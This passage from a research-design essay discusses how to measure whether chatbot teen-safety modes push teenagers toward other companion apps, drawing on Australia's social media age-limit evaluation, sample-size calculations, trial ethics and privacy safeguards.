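Data from the teenager's devices would fill most of this gap. Families who agreed would install software that records which chatbot apps and websites the teenager opens and for how long. If Leah's nightly hour on her old chatbot ended and a companion app appeared on her phone that week, researchers would see the move. With her consent, the company would supply the date her account entered teen mode. The software could also sort her conversations on the phone itself into a few categories, such as homework, role-play and distress, and send researchers only the totals.

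Surveys would cover what devices can't record, such as how lonely a teenager feels or whether she uses a friend's phone. They should start before the safeguard takes effect, and the first follow-up should come within a week or two, since a teenager can try several apps in that time.

Health records would show some of the most serious outcomes, but they can be ambiguous. An alert that works may lead a parent to take a child to a doctor, so more appointments could mean the safeguard is helping. Emergency treatment for self-harm would be a clearer measure of harm.

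### The Australian study and its gaps

The nearest existing model is Australia's evaluation of its social media age limit. According to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation Methodology Report* (2026), the study began with 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with one parent, and surveys them up to five times over two years. Families can also agree to phone tracking and to having their data linked to school test results and records of medical services and prescriptions.

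The study already includes questions about AI chatbots and companions, and two of its surveys fall on either side of OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The six-month survey took place in June and July 2026, just before the launch, and the twelve-month survey runs in November and December. The study's first survey is less useful for studying Character.AI, because the company closed open-ended chat to minors while that survey was under way.

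Phone tracking has been the hardest part. Together, eSafety's methodology report and the fieldwork company's report (Social Research Centre, *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation*, 2026) show how many children dropped out at each step.

| Step | Children |
|---|---|
| Eligible for phone tracking | 3,036 |
| A parent consented | 1,452 |
| The child also agreed | 940 |
| Installed the tracking app | 318 |
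| Still active at the end of January 2026 | 169 |
| Still active at the end of May 2026 | 127 |

Families received A$10 for installing the app and A$15 for each active month, but only about one in 24 eligible children was still taking part in May. Children with something to hide are probably the least likely to agree to tracking, so the tracked group may contain few of the teenagers most likely to switch in secret.

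The tracking app also misses some of the most important ways around a chatbot safeguard. It doesn't record web addresses, because they could reveal who a child is, so it can't detect a companion service that runs in a browser. On iPhones it has to route traffic through its own VPN, and it may not record browsers or other VPNs. A chatbot study could reduce the privacy risk by having the app check each web address on the device against a list of chatbot sites and report only the matches.

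The study described in *Impact of the Social Media Minimum Age Act on Australian young people* (Stevic, 2026) will compare children who lost accounts with those who got round the restrictions, because the law left no unaffected comparison group. Its main method, targeted maximum likelihood estimation, combines a model of the outcome with a model of who adheres to the restrictions. This method can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured.

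The same problem would affect a comparison between teenagers who accept teen mode and those who leave. A lonely teenager is more likely to look for another companion, and may also be more likely to get worse whether she leaves or stays. Unless the researchers measured loneliness well, they would blame the new app for some of the effects of loneliness. Chatbot companies can avoid this problem in a way Australia could not, because they decide when each user gets a safeguard.

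### Launches in different countries

If a company launches teen mode in Canada in March and in New Zealand in September, researchers can compare how teenagers' total chatbot use changes in the two countries between those dates. This assumes that use would have followed the same trend in both countries without the launch.

That assumption could fail because school holidays fall at different times, or because a new law or a widely reported death affects only one country. A company may also launch first where public pressure is strongest, and parents there have probably already started to pay more attention. News of the launch could also make teenagers in the other country more cautious, which would make the comparison understate the benefit.

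More places make the design stronger, because an unusual event in one of them matters less. The study of adult websites, for example, could compare many American states. A chatbot company could do better by introducing the safeguard in 30 or 40 regions in random order.

### Users on either side of a cutoff

ChatGPT removes its teen protections when a user turns 18, so researchers could compare users a few weeks before that birthday with users a few weeks after it. The two groups should be nearly alike in maturity and habits. Other abrupt changes at 18 could also affect the results, because in many countries 18-year-olds can gamble or legally visit pornography sites, and parents may remove the controls on their children's phones. Researchers could allow for this by making the same comparison among people who turned 18 before the protections existed, and subtracting that difference from the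 one found with the protections in place.

Researchers also can't learn much about 14-year-olds from a birthday comparison, and they could miss displacement that happened years earlier. If Leah moves to a companion app at 15 and likes it, she may still be using it at 18. Her use then wouldn't change at her birthday, and researchers might wrongly conclude that teen mode had never affected her.

This design needs a lot of people close to the cutoff. When Barnes and colleagues used it to study Australia's age limit, they planned for 450 adolescents, enough for a good chance of detecting a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%. Few safeguards have an effect that large. A big chatbot company would have far more users to study. If ChatGPT's roughly 100 million users under 18 were spread evenly from 13 to 17, about 1.7 million of them would turn 18 every month.

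The threshold for age prediction provides a similar comparison, and it can include younger teenagers. Suppose an account enters teen mode when its score reaches 50. Accounts that score 49 and 51 should belong to similar people, but only those that score 51 get the restrictions. The comparison assumes that users can't control their scores precisely and that the company changes nothing else at 50.

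Adults can verify their age and leave teen mode, so researchers would have to compare accounts by their original score rather than their later status. Otherwise they would be comparing everyone just below the threshold with only those above it who hadn't left teen mode. Scores also change with use, so a teenager who scores 49 today may enter teen mode next week. For each account, researchers would need a dated record of the four parts of an age check that Ma and colleagues distinguish: the evidence, its evaluation, the resulting claim about age and the decision that follows.

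Account holders' ages are also least clear near the threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, minors held only 7% to 29% of the accounts that a lower threshold added to teen mode. To find 3,200 minors on each side, researchers might have to recruit 11,000 to 44,000 account holders per side and establish their real ages. Even then, the result might not apply to an obvious 13-year-old, whose score would be far from 50.

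### Random offers of help

Researchers could also randomly assign families to three groups. One would be offered help linking a parent's account to the teenager's chatbot account, another would be offered help setting up controls on the phone, and the third would be offered the same help a year later. Any differences between the groups at the start should then be due to chance. This is the only one of the four designs that directly compares two layers of controls, those on the chatbot account and those on the phone.

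The researchers would compare everyone who received an offer, including families who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. Comparing only the families who set up controls would bring back the original problem, since attentive parents are more likely to set them up.

To estimate the effect of the controls themselves, researchers have to assume that the offer changes nothing except whether families use them. But a call about chatbots may also lead a parent to ask Leah about hers, and that conversation could help more than the controls do. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the third group a call of the same length about chatbots, without help with controls. Low take-up would still be a problem, and the results would apply mainly to families who respond to an offer.

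### Friends who switch together

All these comparisons become unreliable if teenagers in one group influence those in the other. Suppose 20 restricted teenagers move to a companion app and each persuades a friend in the comparison group to join. The researchers would find 20 users in each group and no difference, although the safeguard had led 40 teenagers to the app.

Friends can also make a restriction easier to accept. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that Australian teenagers wanted two out of three peers to follow the age limit before they would follow it themselves. Friends probably matter less for chatbots, but they still pass on the names of apps and ways to get past an age check.

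Researchers can keep most friends in the same group by randomising whole schools. A trial in England and Wales did this with NOMO, an app that rewards pupils for using social media less. Staff at the first group of schools encouraged pupils to install it. According to ISRCTN's *NOMO app and teenage social media use*, the other schools joined a waiting list.

Researchers in Bradford plan a larger trial that would randomise school year groups instead. Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world’s first major trial* describes a phone app that sets a daily limit on social media and a night-time curfew. According to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*, the researchers aim to involve about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 in ten schools. Randomising year groups gives them more groups to compare, but friends and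 siblings in different years can still influence one another. If the researchers also recorded chatbot use, they could find out whether limiting social media pushes teenagers towards chatbots.

### How many teenagers the study would need

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough for 80% power at 5% significance. This means that they would detect a real effect of the expected size 80% of the time, and would report an effect 5% of the time if there were none. For two groups with rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each is about:

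7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If a safeguard cut the share of teenagers with risky use on any service from 10% to 8%, the study would need about 3,200 people per group, according to the formula. The other rows in the table show how quickly the required number grows.

| Comparison | Rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Risky use, randomising individuals | 10% and 8% | 3,200 |
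| Risky use, randomising schools | 10% and 8% | 9,600 |
| Risky use, random offers to individuals | 10% and 9.2% | 21,000 |
| Risky use, random offers to schools | 10% and 9.2% | 63,000 |
| A rare outcome, randomising individuals | 0.2% and 0.15% | 110,000 |

Randomising schools rather than individual pupils requires a larger sample because pupils at the same school tend to be alike, so each extra pupil adds less information. If each school has 100 pupils and 2% of the variation in risky use lies between schools, as the table assumes, the sample must be three times as large, which means recruiting 96 schools for each group. The rows for random offers assume that an offer raises the share of families using the controls by 40 percentage points. A fall of 2 points among the families who use the controls because of the offer is then a fall of only 0.8 points across the whole group.

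The rare outcome could be emergency treatment for self-harm. Even with 110,000 people per group, researchers would be comparing about 220 cases with 165. In the Australian study, fewer than 300 families completed the forms for linking health records, so its researchers could expect less than one case of an outcome that affects 0.2% of children.

National health records cover enough people, and they don't depend on families installing anything. But they include every teenager in a region, whether or not the safeguard affected them. If the safeguard affected one teenager in ten, the fall from 0.2% to 0.15% among those teenagers would lower the overall rate only from 0.2% to 0.195%. Detecting that would take about 12 million people per group, which is more than half of all American teenagers aged 13 to 17. One company's safeguard could therefore prevent some serious harm without any feasible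 study detecting the effect.

Researchers should therefore choose a more common main outcome, such as hours of risky use across all services, weighted by harm. Measures that give every teenager a score, such as hours of sleep or level of distress, usually need smaller samples than yes-or-no outcomes.

The study also has to keep its participants. eSafety expects only 450 to 560 of its 4,121 families to complete the final survey. At that rate, a study that needed 6,400 teenagers at the end would have to recruit between 47,000 and 59,000. Retention varies greatly by type of panel. The Social Research Centre estimated that 78% of families from its randomly recruited panel would still take part after two years, compared with 8% from commercial panels that people join by choice. A chatbot study that kept 78% would need to recruit only about 8,200.

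### Whether it is right to withhold a safeguard

It would be wrong to withhold a protection that clearly helps, such as a good reply to a suicidal message. Teen mode is a harder case because nobody knows whether it reduces total harm, and it may push some teenagers towards worse services. Giving it to everyone at once also exposes them to that risk and leaves no comparison group to reveal it. A trial is easiest to justify when it leaves existing protections in place and varies only the timing of a new one or an offer of help. Families in the comparison group should remain free to set up controls on their own.

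An independent board should check the results during the trial and stop it if one group is clearly doing worse. Rare outcomes would take too long to show a pattern, so the board would have to watch more common warning signs, such as rising distress in the surveys.

Researchers also have to decide what to do if the data suggest that a child is in danger. They can't just keep watching, but contacting her parents might expose secrets that have nothing to do with the danger. The software on the phone could show crisis resources immediately, and a trained clinician could decide whether anyone needs to step in. Both groups would have to get the same help. This would make the comparison group safer than teenagers outside the study and could hide part of the safeguard's benefit, but protecting the participants matters more.

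### Protecting teenagers' privacy

The Australian study protects privacy by keeping children's identities apart from their answers. eSafety's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) explains that the regulator analyses data labelled with a code and can't connect the code to a name. A separate government-accredited body links the health and school records, so nobody holds all the data in identifiable form. An unusual combination of details could still identify a child, so the researchers replace postcodes with broad categories and hide or combine very small groups.

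Chatbot conversations reveal more about a teenager than a list of apps does, which is a strong reason to keep the text on her phone. Researchers also need to avoid telling parents what they learn, except in an emergency. A teenager who expects her mother to see the results will hide her role-play or refuse to take part. eSafety acknowledges that a parent may be in the room while a child answers its survey, so questions about romance might work better on the teenager's own phone at a time she chooses.

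Requiring a parent's consent protects younger children, but it excludes many teenagers who hide their chatbot use. The Australian study lets those aged 14 and over consent to record linkage themselves. An ethics committee might also let teenagers consent to a short anonymous survey, which would at least show how those missing from the main study differ from those in it.

### Fixing the analysis in advance and getting company data

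A chatbot study would give researchers many ways to find a favorable result. If a safeguard had no effect and they tested 20 unrelated outcomes at 5% significance, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. They can guard against this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the main outcome and the analysis before they see the results. Barnes and colleagues published their plan before collecting follow-up data. For a chatbot study, the plan should also set the harm weights and the list of alternative services, with a rule for adding new apps as they appear.

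A stricter significance level further reduces the risk of false positives but requires more people. In its three-month report, eSafety used a 1% level because it was making many comparisons. At that level, detecting a fall in risky use from 10% to 8% would take about 4,800 people per group, compared with 3,200 at the 5% level.

Researchers would need companies to supply teen-mode dates, age-prediction scores and records of alerts, and those companies shouldn't be able to suppress findings they dislike. The Australian study's agreements with universities are a good model. Under them, academics choose their own methods, and eSafety may check manuscripts for factual errors and confidential information but can't prevent publication.

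Existing legal rights to data cover only part of what researchers need. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks, including harm to minors. It doesn't give them the same access to small companion sites, where some teenagers may go after their accounts are restricted elsewhere. California's new chatbot law will require independent audits, but auditing one company can't show whether a teenager has moved to another company's chatbot.

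Teenagers could also supply some of the data themselves. European and British law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that a company, even a small one, holds about them. A teenager in a study could request her records from each chatbot she uses, remove anything she wants to keep private and share the rest with the researchers. This would work well for a large service with a download button, but a lone developer running a companion site from another country might never reply.
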